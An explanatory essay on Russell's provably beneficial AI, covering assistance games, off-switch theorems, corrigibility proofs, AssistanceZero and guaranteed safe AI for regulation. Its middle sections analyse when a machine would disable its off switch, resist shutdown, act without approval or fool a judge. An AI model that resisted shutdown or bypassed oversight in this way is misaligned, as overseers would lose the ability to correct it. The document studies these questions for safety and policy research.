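# Shared design principles for provably beneficial AI and how regulators could use them

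## What is provably beneficial AI, and why would policy need a design template for it?

Provably beneficial AI is AI for which someone can prove, under stated assumptions, that people are better off with it than without it. Nobody yet knows how to build a general-purpose system of this kind. Its best-known advocate, the Berkeley computer scientist Stuart Russell, argues that lawmakers will not know what to require until researchers agree on design templates for such systems. A design template here means a reusable system structure that comes with its assumptions, the properties it must have and a method for proving them, and that lets developers fill in the details for a given use.

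### The standard model and what is wrong with it

AI researchers took their working definition of intelligence from philosophy and economics, where a rational person is one who acts to achieve their objectives. Applied to machines, this definition gives what Russell (2022), in *If We Succeed*, calls the standard model, in which people write down a fixed objective and the machine works out how to achieve it. A navigation program gets a cost function, such as journey time, and searches for the route to the destination that minimises it. A reinforcement learning system gets a reward function, which assigns a number to each step, and learns by trial and error which behaviour has the highest expected total. Control engineers, statisticians and economists set up their problems in much the same way.

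Russell objects that people can almost never write their objectives down completely and correctly. His usual example, set out at length in *Human Compatible* (Russell, 2019), is the algorithm that chooses what users see on social media. The company gives it a measurable target, the probability that the user clicks. The algorithm can score well by learning what the user likes, but it can also score well by changing the user's tastes to make them more predictable, because it is easier to supply a predictable user with things they will click on.

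It is less clear how much harm this has done. In the book, Russell blamed such algorithms for a resurgence of fascism, among other things. Three years later, in *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control*, Russell (2022) claimed only that the effect may be contributing to polarisation. In *Book Review*, on his blog Slate Star Codex, Scott Alexander cited research that found no rise in support for right-wing populism from social media use. He also cited studies in which YouTube's algorithm did not tend to radicalise viewers, though those studies may not hold for older versions of it. The example therefore shows how a written objective can differ from the intended one, but it is weak evidence of actual harm.

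A wrong objective matters little while the machine is weak, since its owner can notice the problem, switch the machine off and try again. A more capable machine has a reason to prevent its owner from switching it off, because it cannot achieve its objective once it is off. Russell therefore thinks that the standard model gets worse as AI improves, and that it works only where the objective is sure to be right or people can easily reset the system.

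In the talk *AI: What If We Succeed?*, Russell (2024) pointed out that developers train today's language models to imitate people rather than giving them a fixed objective. He thinks this is worse, because people pursue goals, and a system that imitates them well probably acquires something like their goals and pursues them for itself. He mentions chatbots that try to persuade users to marry them. He bases this argument on Occam's razor, the preference for simple explanations, and offered no measurements. The objection to fixed objectives still applies when developers then train a language model by reinforcement learning, since somebody has to choose the reward.

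### Three principles for developers

Russell's alternative is a machine that pursues people's objectives without being sure what they are. He sums it up in three principles:

1. The machine's only objective is to realise human preferences as far as possible.
2. The machine starts out uncertain about what those preferences are.
3. Human behaviour is the ultimate source of evidence about them.

Russell wrote these principles to guide researchers and developers, not as laws for machines to follow. He uses "preferences" to cover everything a person cares about, however far in the future. If someone could watch two films of lives they might lead, each detailed enough to count as an experience, their preference would be their ranking of the two lives. An earlier version of the principles, in Russell's book chapter *Provably Beneficial Artificial Intelligence*, referred to human "values". He later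 avoided the word because readers thought he wanted to install a single moral code in every machine, whereas he has in mind a separate predictive model for each person.

A machine is uncertain about what people want when it assigns probabilities to the different possibilities and revises them as evidence comes in. In Alexander's example, a person tells a machine to make paperclips. The machine puts most of its probability on "turn this metal rod into paperclips" and a little on "turn the whole world into paperclips". A wrong guess would take it further from what the person wants, so it asks first. If the person lunges for the off switch, the machine treats the lunge as evidence that its current course is a mistake.

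Uncertainty about preferences changes a machine's behaviour only if the machine can learn more about them. Suppose a machine does not know whether its owner prefers tea or coffee and cannot find out. The best it can do is maximise the average of the two possible objectives, so it will behave exactly like a machine with one fixed objective. Its behaviour will differ if the owner can still answer a question or complain. Russell therefore argues that the main difference between his model and the standard one is that information about preferences flows from people to machines while the machines are running. Researchers have formalised this idea as the assistance game, a mathematical model in which a person and a machine share a payoff that only the person knows at the start.

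The economist Robin Hanson objects, in *Russell's Human Compatible*, that this is a huge and expensive thing to ask of AI and its neighbouring fields. Simple fixed objectives let engineers build a GPS or a trading program as a separate module, and Hanson reads Russell as wanting each such program to consult one vast model of everything that everybody prefers. But Russell keeps the standard model as a special case where people can fully specify the relevant objectives within the machine's scope of action. A GPS that only suggests a route comes fairly close to meeting that condition, but Hanson's concern about expense does apply to a trading program that can move a market, which does not come close.

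### What a proof can establish

A mathematical proof guarantees its conclusion only if its axioms are true. This is not a problem in pure mathematics, where people define the objects they reason about. But a proof that an AI design will benefit people has to start from claims about computers, people and their surroundings. If one of those claims is false, Russell writes, the proof applies only to an imaginary world.

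He has used "provably beneficial" for claims of quite different strength. The modest version compares a person's prospects with and without the machine. If V(with) is the value the person can expect when the machine is available, and V(without) the value when it is not, the theorem has the form

V(with) ≥ V(without).

In the earlier chapter, Russell reported that in some cases the left side is provably higher, whatever the person's preferences are. By 2022 he was claiming, more cautiously, that the machine has non-negative value to people under certain assumptions about its initial beliefs. This is a low standard, since a machine that did nothing would meet it.

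Russell hopes researchers will eventually prove a more ambitious theorem. It would start from a machine with specified components, connections and learning algorithms, and conclude that, with very high probability, its behaviour will be almost as valuable to people as the best that any machine with the same computing power and physical abilities could manage. The result would have to hold however intelligent the components became. It could not guarantee perfect behaviour, which is beyond any real computer, and it could not offer certainty, because a machine that learns can always be unlucky. If a fair roulette wheel landed on zero forty times in a row, for example, a sensible learner would conclude that someone had rigged it. Russell admitted in 2019 that such a theorem was a long way off for really intelligent machines, and he described "provably beneficial" as an aspiration rather than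 a promise.

Engineers often work with false assumptions. A structural engineer may calculate the forces on a beam as if it were perfectly rigid, and the answer will still be useful if those forces would bend a real beam only slightly. But a false assumption can also make a proof fail in practice. Cryptographers have proved protocols secure on the assumption that everything happens inside a digital system, and attackers have then recovered passwords by listening to the keyboard or measuring voltages on the power line. The problem is worse for AI, where many of the existing theorems assume that humans are rational. Russell compares this assumption to the rigid beam, but adds that people are not even close to rational. AI researchers also lack the long experience that tells structural engineers when a simplification is safe.

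Some people who share Russell's fears about advanced AI don't think a proof of safety is worth waiting for. *Are you saying we need provably safe AI?*, a page on the companion website to a 2025 book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, argues that proving a superintelligence will be good is probably impossible even in principle. Whoever writes the proof might be wrong about how the real world works. Russell agrees that this could happen, but he thinks an argument with imperfect assumptions can still be worth having, as it is for the beam. He seems right about that much, because a proof gives other people a list of assumptions to examine, whereas a successful test covers only the circumstances of the test. For AI, though, the list includes claims about human behaviour that nobody yet knows how to check.

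A sound proof can also mislead if the specification is wrong. Engineers distinguish verification, which checks that a system meets its specification, from validation, which checks that the specification describes what people want. A social media company could fully verify its recommender and prove only that it maximises clicks. Russell makes the same point without using these terms when he says we need to be sure that "what is guaranteed is actually what we want".

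Russell's own principles do not remove the validation problem. Nobody has to write down the full objective any more, but somebody still has to write the rule the machine uses to infer preferences from behaviour, and that rule can be wrong. A machine that assumed people always act rationally might infer that a chess player who blundered and lost had wanted to lose. It could then help the player lose again and still pass verification. Russell advises anyone who proves a system safe to check whether the assumptions were unrealistically strong or the definition of safety too weak. When a proof fails, he wants researchers to repair the design rather than add a convenient assumption. For instance, if a proof fails because a program might alter its own code, they should remove its incentive to do so rather than assume that the code stays fixed.

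### From consensus to regulation

Russell argues that lawmakers need design templates to write effective rules for AI. A rule that AI systems "must be safe and controllable" would carry no weight, he wrote in *Human Compatible*, because the terms have no precise meaning and engineers have no widely known method for ensuring safety or controllability. In the two 2022 essays, he proposes that researchers first complete the theory and algorithms, then show that they work in useful products such as digital assistants or household robots, and then reach a consensus on a set of design templates. Policymakers would then have "some concrete guidance on what sorts of regulations might make sense".

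In the last stage, as the book describes it, software might have to conform to a template before anyone could sell it or connect it to the internet, much as an app has to pass tests before Apple or Google will offer it in their stores. Vendors could propose new templates if they proved that these met the agreed requirements for safety and controllability. There would also be ways to report problems and update systems that behaved badly.

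Regulation may not have to wait for a design template. Medicines regulators require clinical trials without prescribing how to design a molecule, and Russell himself holds up the pharmaceutical industry as a contrast to software, where companies can release a product to billions of people with no outside oversight. His best reply would be that good test results do not prove a system will work in other circumstances. Where trials can cover the conditions of use reasonably well, a regulator could start without a template. The argument for a template is strongest for capable, general systems that will encounter situations no tester thought of.

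Russell expects industry to have reasons to accept strict standards early, because one bad failure can damage every company in the field. He suggests that a single household robot that cooked the family cat for dinner would put the whole domestic robot industry out of business. He also notes evidence against this view, including the race to release self-driving cars and Silicon Valley's habitual resistance to rules, and the claim needs to be tested against how companies have behaved. He is less hopeful about enforcement, because someone bent on misuse could ignore the templates altogether, and he takes little comfort from the world's record against malware.

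By 2024 he had changed the proposal. He now argued that "safe" is too general a property to define, so regulators should draw red lines around obviously unacceptable acts and make developers prove that their systems will not cross them. His examples include systems that copy themselves without permission, break into other computers or advise terrorists on biological weapons. This requires much less than proving that a system is beneficial. It also partly reverses the order of the 2022 proposal, because regulators can set red lines before researchers agree on a design. The red lines then put pressure on companies to find designs about which they can make high-confidence statements. Developers would still need some method of proof, and a template remains one way to supply it.

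### One rule in four forms

Discussions of AI policy often fail to distinguish between principles, templates, standards and laws. Following a single rule, "ask before an irreversible act", through all four helps distinguish them. The example used here is a hypothetical AI agent that handles a small firm's payments and files.

As a principle, the rule is advice to designers that the system should get a person's consent before it does something irreversible. This fits well with Russell's second principle, because a machine that is unsure what people want can learn from a complaint and correct a reversible mistake, but a complaint about a permanently deleted archive comes too late. The principle doesn't specify what counts as irreversible or whose consent is sufficient.

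A template gives the advice a structure. One component of the agent proposes actions, and a separate gate controls access to the bank account and the file system. The gate holds back any action on a list of irreversible ones until an authorised person has approved that particular action. The property to prove is that no listed action ever runs without prior approval. Engineers could try to prove it by examining the gate, even if they do not understand the component that proposes actions. The template must also state the proof's assumptions, which are that the list is complete, the agent has no route around the gate, and the approver has seen an accurate description of the action. Developers fill in the list and name the approvers for their own product.

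A technical standard fills in details that the template leaves open, so that two inspectors of the same product reach the same conclusion. It might define an act as irreversible if the firm could not restore the earlier state within 24 hours. It might also specify what an approval request must display and which tests the gate must pass. Standards bodies write these standards, and companies usually don't have to follow them unless a law or contract requires it.

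The legal requirement creates the duty. A statute could ban companies from selling agents with access to payments unless those agents obtain approval before irreversible actions. It would have to specify who is responsible for a breach, which authority checks compliance and what the penalty is. It could also accept the technical standard as one way of complying, so that engineers could revise the 24-hour figure without going back to the legislature.

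If lawmakers go straight from the principle to the statute, they get a rule much like the one Russell dismissed, and each company decides for itself which acts are irreversible. A template and a standard would narrow that freedom, though they would not guarantee that the rule works. The proof about the gate would still hold in a firm where one manager receives two hundred requests a day and approves them all unread. That is a failure of validation, and the remedy is probably an ordinary one, such as a limit in the standard on how many requests one person may handle.

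## What can be proved about a machine that is unsure what people want?

Researchers have proved two main results about a machine that is unsure what people want. Under certain assumptions, people can expect to be no worse off with the machine than without it, and the machine has a reason to let them switch it off. Both results come from the assistance game, and most arguments about them concern the game's assumptions.

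### How an assistance game works

Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, defined the game for one person and one machine. It has six parts:

- a set S of states the world can be in
- a set of actions for the person and another for the machine
- transition probabilities T, which give the chance of each next state once both have acted
- a set Θ of possible preferences, with a reward function R(s, a_H, a_R; θ) that gives the value to the person of the two actions a_H and a_R in state s if their preferences are θ
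- a probability distribution P₀ over the starting state and θ, which both players know
- a discount factor γ between 0 and 1, which sets how much later rewards count.

The game starts with a randomly drawn state and value of θ. Only the person sees θ. At each step, both players see the state, choose their actions and then see each other's actions. They receive the same reward, although the machine does not see it. A solution is a pair of strategies, one for each player, that gives the highest expected total reward.

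The machine starts with the probabilities in P₀, its prior, and revises them by Bayes' rule whenever the person acts:

new belief in θ ∝ old belief in θ × probability that a person with preferences θ would act this way.

The last factor is a model of human behaviour, which somebody has to supply. An older technique, inverse reinforcement learning, assumes that the person does the task as efficiently as possible, as if no machine were observing. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that this is generally not the best way to behave when a machine is there to help.

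One of their examples involves paperclips and staples. The person makes two items, and the machine then makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. A paperclip is worth θ and a staple 1 − θ. A person with θ = 0.48 slightly prefers staples and would make two of them if working alone. A machine that saw two staples and assumed the person was working alone would conclude only that θ was below 0.5. If it had started with all values of θ equally likely, its average estimate would now be 0.25, and it would make 90 staples, worth 46.8 to this person. If the person makes one of each instead, the machine concludes that they have little preference and makes 50 of each, worth 50. The person gives up 0.04 on their own items and gains 3.2 on the machine's. Nobody programmed the person to teach or the machine to learn, but both players benefit when they do so because they share a reward.

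Solving these games takes a lot of computation. In a general cooperative game where both players have private information, the computation required is doubly exponential. Here only θ is private, so Hadfield-Menell and colleagues could reduce the game to a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), a planning problem for a single decision-maker who cannot see the whole state. They also showed that the machine needs to track only the current state and its current belief about θ, not the history of play. *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues, 2018) reduces the computation by a further exponential factor and shows how to relax the assumption that the person is rational.

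### Why the machine should do no harm on average

The first result is that V(with) ≥ V(without), which Russell says holds under certain assumptions about the "support and bias" of the machine's prior. Suppose the machine can always stand idle, and that an idle machine leaves the person exactly where they would be without one. The pair can then choose a strategy in which the machine idles and the person carries on alone, which is worth V(without). A solution is at least as good as every other strategy open to them, so V(with) cannot be lower.

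The support of a prior is the set of preferences to which it gives a probability above zero. If a person's real preferences lie outside that set, nothing the person does will lead the machine to consider those preferences, because Bayes' rule multiplies the prior probability, which is zero. Bias presumably refers to a prior that misjudges how common preferences are. If the machine's prior has 90% of people wanting something that only 10% want, the average it maximises will differ from the average that real people get.

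Even with a perfect prior, the result concerns an average over possible people, so someone with rare tastes can still lose by getting help that suits everybody else. The result also assumes that the person follows their half of the best pair of strategies. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that this pair represents what the person and the machine could achieve if they coordinated perfectly beforehand. But the owner of a household robot has never seen the robot's half of the plan.

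### The off-switch game

The second result, *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016), is about a machine deciding whether to take a single action worth U to a person. The person knows U, but the machine has only a probability distribution over it. The machine can act immediately without consulting the person, which yields U. It can switch itself off, which yields 0. Or it can propose the action and wait for the person to either allow it or switch the machine off.

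A rational person allows the action if U is positive and blocks it if U is negative. Waiting therefore yields U in the good cases and 0 in the bad ones, for an average of E[max(U, 0)]. Without asking, the machine can get either E[U] or 0, whichever is higher. Since max(U, 0) is never less than U and never less than 0, its average cannot be less than either of those:

E[max(U, 0)] ≥ max(E[U], 0).

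Waiting is strictly better if the machine thinks U could be positive and could also be negative.

Suppose the machine assigns equal probability to every value of U between −40 and 60. Acting at once yields 10 on average. If it waits, the person allows the action only when U is positive, which has a 60% chance and an average value of 30, so waiting yields 18 on average. The difference of 8 is the expected harm that the person's veto prevents, because there is a 40% chance that U is negative, with an average loss of 20. For the same reason, free information cannot hurt a decision-maker who can ignore it. The result depends on the person's choice being connected to U. If a wiring fault switched the machine off at random half the time, waiting would yield only 5 on average, and the machine would do better to bypass the switch.

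People make mistakes, of course. Let the person choose wrongly with probability e, whatever the value of U. When they choose wrongly, they block every good action and allow every bad one, which yields −8 on average. Waiting is then worth

18(1 − e) − 8e = 18 − 26e,

which beats acting at once only if e is below 8/26, or about 31%.

This person misjudges disasters as often as trifles. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues used a gentler model, in which the person allows the action with probability 1/(1 + exp(−U/β)) and a higher β means a less rational person. With β = 10, the person would allow an action worth −5 about 38% of the time, but an action worth −40 less than 2% of the time. A given overall error rate does less damage when the errors fall mostly on decisions that matter little. For a machine whose belief about U follows a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ², they showed that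 the gain from waiting is

σ² × (average slope) − |μ| × (probability that the person overrules the machine's best guess),

where the slope measures how quickly the person becomes more likely to allow the action as U rises. The machine gains more from waiting when it is less sure of U and the person is better at telling good actions from bad. If a self-driving car is taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool, neither condition holds, and the car should not offer the toddler an off switch.

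The incentive disappears once the machine is certain that U is positive. If it thinks U lies between 0 and 60, acting yields 30 on average, and so does waiting for a rational person. If the person errs even 5% of the time, waiting yields only 28.5, so the machine does better to bypass them. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) contains a similar result for a machine that uses a learned model to estimate a person's preferences from their signals. If the person is less than fully rational, the machine will leave its switch alone only if it is uncertain.

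Designers cannot solve this by making the machine as uncertain as possible. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that a machine is most useful when its uncertainty matches the evidence it has. Extra uncertainty strengthens its incentive to wait but makes it less helpful, and the loss grows with the number of available actions. Waiting must also place little or no burden on the person. In the example above, the machine would stop asking if each interruption left the person worse off by more than 8, and as it becomes more certain about U, even a small burden will be enough.

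### Errors the machine cannot learn about

Corrigibility is the property of letting people correct or switch off a system without resistance. The off-switch theorem derives it from the machine's own reasoning, so it may fail if that reasoning starts from an error. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) shows this with a small example. A safe action is worth 1 to the person, and a risky action is worth 2 − 52θ. θ is equally likely to be 0 or 1, so the risky action is worth either 2 or −50. In one machine in ten, a programming error has flipped a sign, and the machine calculates the value of the risky action as 2 + 52θ. That is more than 1 for either value of θ, so the faulty machine takes the risky action whatever the person orders, even if the order is to shut down. The order gives the machine information about θ, but that information doesn't correct the flipped sign. In the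 5% of cases where the machine is faulty and θ is 1, the person loses 50. This reduces the person's average outcome by 2.5, and the other cases can add at most 1.9, so the average is negative.

Carey then tried hard-coding the machine to obey a shutdown order. The person can now order the safe action and shut down any machine that does something else, which gives an expected value of 0.9. But the faulty machine will avoid the button if it can reach its goal by a route where the button doesn't work. Giving the machine a large reward for shutting down makes the working machines shut down as well. Another patch gives the machine exactly the reward it would have expected had it stayed on. This works if avoiding the button would slightly reduce the machine's reward, but fails if avoiding it would slightly increase the reward.

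The off-switch theorem still holds here, since it applies only to machines with correct beliefs about what the person's reward could be. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues told designers to represent the machine's uncertainty accurately, and a machine that allowed for a flipped sign could learn from the shutdown order. Carey replies that the machine would have to allow for every error that might matter. Exact reasoning over so many possibilities is intractable, and any shortcuts would also have to be free of bugs. He concluded that the theorems are "no substitute for a working shutdown button", and he would prefer a guarantee that depended on much less, such as the correctness of one small verified module. He seems right, because people want an off switch for when everything else has failed. The approval gate on the payments agent, described earlier, is much closer to Carey's module than to an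 assistance game.

A machine can also have the right list of possible preferences but a poor model of how people act on them. Lazarski and Fisac (2026), in *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, studied a robot that helps a person build one of two shapes out of blocks. At one point, a person who wants the first shape has to put the next block at the side, while a person who wants the second can put it at the side or on top. The robot assumes that the person acts as if alone and has no preference between equally efficient moves. When it sees a block go to the side, its belief in the first shape rises from b to at most 2b/(1 + b). If it started at 25%, its belief rises to at most 40%, so it finishes the second shape. If b is below a third, no move by the person will make the robot build the first shape, even if the robot assumes that the person is more rational.

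They fix this by having the robot treat the person's move as a deliberate message. Someone who wanted the second shape would have put the block on top to make that clear, so a block at the side must mean the first shape. Lazarski and Fisac proved that, in games where both players can work out an unambiguous match between goals and actions, one round of this reasoning identifies the goal in a single step and gives an optimal solution. They checked the result on the block-building task, but real tasks often lack such an unambiguous match.

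### What happens when the machine has finished learning

In the off-switch game, the machine can learn about U only from the person's decision. In practice it could learn in many other ways. Suppose it could disable its switch, read the person's correspondence until it knew U, and then act only if U was positive. In the worked example this would yield 18, compared with 15.4 from waiting for a person who errs 10% of the time, so the machine should disable the switch. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues mentioned this possibility in their conclusion as an important limitation of the model.

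Eliezer Yudkowsky has made a more general version of the argument, which he calls the problem of fully updated deference. A machine of this kind defers to people because they can tell it something it doesn't know. Once it has learned all it can, it has no reason to defer. Even if it is still uncertain, it will maximise the average of the remaining possibilities, as the machine does in the tea-or-coffee example.

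Defenders of assistance games can reply that this is no loss, because a machine that knows what the person wants will do it, and the person will have no reason to switch it off. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues noted that a machine could know a person's preferences perfectly and still lack some fact about the world that makes its plan disastrous. If the person knows that fact, the switch is still useful. The reply also assumes that the machine has learned the right answer. Carey's faulty machine can learn everything there is to learn about θ and will still do the wrong thing. The disagreement is therefore about whether designers can get the prior and the reward function right before they lose the ability to correct them, and the off-switch theorem does not show that they can.

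### When the machine knows something the person doesn't

The original off-switch game also assumes that the person knows everything relevant that the machine knows. Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024), in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, dropped this assumption. (Russell is one of the co-authors.) In their main example, a person wants to delete some files. The person knows whether their computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of an operating system, and the machine doesn't. The machine knows whether its code is of a legacy or a modern type, and the person doesn't. All four combinations are equally likely, with these payoffs if the code runs:

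| | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the machine always asks first, the person should refuse on version 1.0, where the two possible payoffs average −1, and agree on version 2.0, where they average 2, for an expected payoff of 1. The pair does best if the machine runs legacy code without asking and asks only about modern code. Version 1.0 then yields 3 with legacy code and 0 with modern code, version 2.0 yields −1 and 5, and the expected payoff is 7/4. A machine whose only goal is to help a perfectly rational person will therefore sometimes act without asking.

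Garber and colleagues proved that a machine can always defer without loss if the person knows everything the machine knows, and never needs to defer if it knows everything the person knows. In some games between these extremes, giving the person more information or the machine less makes the machine defer less often, the opposite of what one might expect. This happens partly because the machine's question gives the person information. In the file example, a person who knows the machine's strategy can tell from the question that the code is modern.

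Communication solves the problem in this example. If the machine tells the person which type of code it has and then waits, the person can allow only the two good combinations, and the average payoff rises to 2. In general, Garber and colleagues showed that the machine can always defer if it can communicate everything it has observed. This is not guaranteed when communication is limited, and limited communication can even make the machine defer less. Communication with a capable AI system is likely to be limited, because the system will have observed far more than anyone has time to read.

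The machine in the file example does nothing against the person's interests, since both the person and the machine do better when it acts alone. It would meet a regulator's requirement that machines be beneficial, but not a requirement that they wait for permission. The two requirements are no longer equivalent once the machine has information the person lacks.

### Does the machine have to value learning?

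*Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (Neth, 2025) raises two doubts about the decision theory behind the off-switch result. The first is that an AI agent might not value learning. The principle that free information never hurts holds for agents that maximise expected value and revise their beliefs by Bayes' rule, but some theories of rational choice allow agents to refuse free information, for example because of how they treat risk. Designers could avoid this problem if they could make the machine maximise expected value, but developers of today's systems train neural networks and have no direct way to install a decision rule.

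Neth's second doubt is that even an agent that values learning might fail to learn people's actual preferences. This matters because the off-switch result depends on what the machine believes about the person. If the machine believed the person had a 40% chance of choosing wrongly, it would value waiting at 18 − 26 × 0.4 = 7.6, less than the 10 it expects from acting, even if the person were completely reliable. A proof would therefore have to cover how the machine models the people who supervise it.

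### Making deference a separate goal

Some researchers prefer to build deference in directly rather than have the machine work out for itself that deferring is useful, but this is also difficult. *The shutdown problem* (*Philosophical Studies*, 2024) contains three theorems suggesting that agents that satisfy some seemingly innocuous conditions will often try to get their shutdown button pressed or stop it from being pressed, even when they have to give something up to do so.

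*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (Nayebi, 2025) starts from five criteria that Nate Soares and colleagues set out in 2015. The agent should shut down when asked, should not stop people from pressing the shutdown button, should not press the button itself, should build only successors that also obey shutdown commands, and should otherwise do its task. Nayebi proves that no single reward function can satisfy all five across a class of environments in which the agent can shut down, can tamper with its own reward, and can reach catastrophic states that its reward function wrongly scores as positive.

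His alternative uses five separate scores, in order of priority:

1. deference, which is +1 if the agent waits for a person's decision and −1 if it acts alone or shuts itself off
2. switch access, which falls if the agent's action changes the chance that the off switch will work
3. truthfulness, which is +1 if every message the agent sends is true and −1 otherwise
4. low impact, which falls as the action changes how well the agent could achieve a range of other goals
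5. ordinary usefulness at the task, which must stay within fixed bounds.

The agent maximises a weighted sum, with weights far enough apart that gains on lower-priority criteria can never outweigh a loss on a higher-priority one. For example, suppose the weights are 10 for deference, 7 for switch access, 6 for truthfulness, 5 for impact and 1 for the task, and the task is worth between −1 and 1 before weighting. An agent that acts without waiting loses 20 points on deference. It could gain at most 12 on truthfulness, 5 on impact and 2 on the task, and it cannot gain on switch access because waiting already leaves the switch intact. The most it could gain is therefore 19 points, so acting without waiting always lowers its total. Nayebi proved that, with suitable weights, the best strategy in a one-step game meets every criterion except the one about successors, which does not arise in a single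 step. A further theorem extends the guarantee to agents that act over many steps and create copies of themselves.

This avoids the difficulty Garber and colleagues found, because the agent waits regardless of who knows what. But an agent that sends no messages counts as perfectly truthful, so only the lowest-ranked score gives it a reason to tell the person which type of code it has. If it stays silent in the file example, the pair earns 1 instead of 7/4.

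Nayebi also proved that corrigibility and benefit are logically independent. An agent can obey every shutdown command and still do harm on average, or resist shutdown and do good. To prove that people benefit from his agent, he needs two more assumptions, both from earlier work by Carey and Tom Everitt. The person must switch the agent off whenever their evidence suggests that its action would be worse than shutdown, and shutdown must not be harmful on average. The first assumption would fail for the manager who approves two hundred requests a day without reading them.

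In practice, developers would have to train a model to produce the five scores. Nayebi's one-step theorem covers this case and bounds the probability of failure in proportion to the errors in the learned scores and in the agent's planning. However, it requires the learned total to be close to the true one for every possible course of events, which tests on a sample of cases cannot establish. Nayebi accepts that this leaves the ordinary machine learning problem of covering enough cases and generalising from them. The guarantee also no longer holds if an attacker rewrites the agent. Nayebi proved that no general procedure can decide whether an arbitrary altered agent will ever violate corrigibility, although checks over a fixed number of steps are feasible.

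### AssistanceZero: an assistance game in Minecraft

Until recently, researchers had solved only very small assistance games, with fewer than 20 possible goals. In *AssistanceZero*, Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025) built one with over 10^400 possible goals, each a different house. An AI assistant helps a person build the house in a simplified version of the video game Minecraft, but only the person can see the plan. Each player can move, place a block or break a block within a grid of 11 × 10 × 10 positions. Both score +1 for every correct change and −1 for every incorrect one.

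Laidlaw and colleagues first tried PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. It easily built a known house, but a basic PPO assistant that had to guess the plan built almost nothing. Early in training, it had apparently learned mainly that placing blocks tends to lose points. One variant rewarded the assistant only for its own correct blocks. The researchers warned that this was no longer an assistance game and could be dangerous, because the assistant might gain by preventing the person from building. Even the best PPO variant built only about 7% of the house.

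AssistanceZero separates predicting the person's goal from choosing actions. It extends AlphaZero, which reached superhuman strength at chess and Go by searching through possible moves, guided by a neural network that suggests moves and estimates how good a position is. AssistanceZero's network also predicts which block belongs at each location and what the person will do next, so the search can choose actions without being given the goal. Working with the same simulated person as the PPO assistants, it built 27% of the house and cut the person's actions from 200 to 158.

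The assistant also needed a model of human builders to train with. Models that only maximised reward imitated people poorly. One finished 79% of a house in three minutes, while real people finished 25%. The best model combined imitation of recorded players with some forward planning, and finished 26%. The theorems' assumption of a rational person was badly wrong even for stacking blocks.

Laidlaw and colleagues then compared their assistant with two others that they had trained more like commercial AI products. The pretrained assistant predicted the person's next action, much as code-completion tools do. The fine-tuned assistant also learned to imitate an expert human helper. With a simulated person, the results were as follows:

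| Assistant | House completed | Person's actions | Share built by assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90.0% | 245 | – |
| Pretrained | 89.8% | 240 | 2.3% |
| Fine-tuned | 90.4% | 241 | 2.9% |
| AssistanceZero | 92.6% | 179 | 26.0% |

In a study with real players, each participant built the same house five times. After one practice build, they built it alone, with the fine-tuned assistant, with AssistanceZero and with a human expert, in random order. They gave AssistanceZero an average helpfulness rating of 3.1 out of 5, compared with 1.7 for the fine-tuned assistant and 4.0 for the human expert. They also needed significantly fewer actions with AssistanceZero than alone. Several were impressed by how it learned from corrections. When a player broke one or two misplaced blocks, it would break the rest.

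These results show that assistance games can work with an enormous number of possible goals, which many researchers had doubted. But they do not show that the theorems apply to the resulting assistant, because the non-negative-value result concerns exact solutions and AssistanceZero finds an approximate one, for one fixed model of the person. The game also has no off switch. Laidlaw and colleagues did not compare AssistanceZero with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which developers use to train chatbots on people's ratings of their answers, because they thought it would be too hard for people to rate single moves in Minecraft.

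Laidlaw and colleagues outline how the approach could replace RLHF in language models, but leave this for future work. The players' actions would be chat messages, and the hidden preferences would be descriptions of tasks people might want done. One language model would play the person during training, and another would read the task description and judge whether the assistant had completed it. The assistant would have a reason to ask clarifying questions, because its reward would depend on the whole conversation rather than on a single answer. It would also gain less by fooling the user, since the judge would still mark the task as unfinished. However, the judge's verdict stands in for the person's real preferences, so an assistant that learned to fool the judge would have the same kind of wrong reward as Carey's faulty machine.

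## What can be proved by checking a system against a model of the world?

Engineers can prove that an AI system's effects will stay within set limits, as long as the world behaves as a mathematical model predicts. Sometimes they instead prove that the probability of the system exceeding the limits is small, such as less than one in a million. Both kinds of proof depend on the model being accurate but not on the system having the right goals or beliefs, so they avoid the problem Carey found with machines that reason from a faulty starting point.

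### World model, specification and verifier

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) introduced the term "guaranteed safe AI" for a family of approaches that work this way. Its 17 authors include Russell, the deep learning pioneer Yoshua Bengio and the physicist Max Tegmark. Another author, Ben Goldhaber, recalled in *Guaranteed Safe AI?*, an episode of the podcast The Cognitive Revolution, that several of them had met at the 2023 AI safety summit at Bletchley Park and noticed that their separate research plans were converging.

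A guaranteed safe system needs three components, and each has a condition to meet:

1. The world model must predict how the system's outputs will affect its surroundings.
2. The safety specification must state, in the terms of the world model, which effects are acceptable.
3. The verifier must give a quantitative guarantee that the system meets the specification relative to the world model, with a proof certificate that others can audit.

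A hypothetical warehouse robot shows how a world model and a specification fit together. The world model contains four claims: the robot's sensors detect anyone within 6 metres, its brakes respond within half a second, the brakes then slow the robot by at least 2 metres per second every second, and people walk no faster than 1.5 metres per second. The specification is that the robot never touches a person while moving.

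Suppose the robot is travelling at 2 metres per second when someone appears ahead, walking towards it. It covers 1 metre before the brakes respond and 1 metre while braking. In those 1.5 seconds, the person covers at most 2.25 metres. The gap closes by at most 4.25 metres, which is less than 6, so the robot stops in time. At 3 metres per second the gap could close by 6.75 metres, and the proof fails. The verifier can therefore approve a speed limiter set to 2 metres per second. The proof holds however the robot's neural network chooses a route, because the network can't override the limiter.

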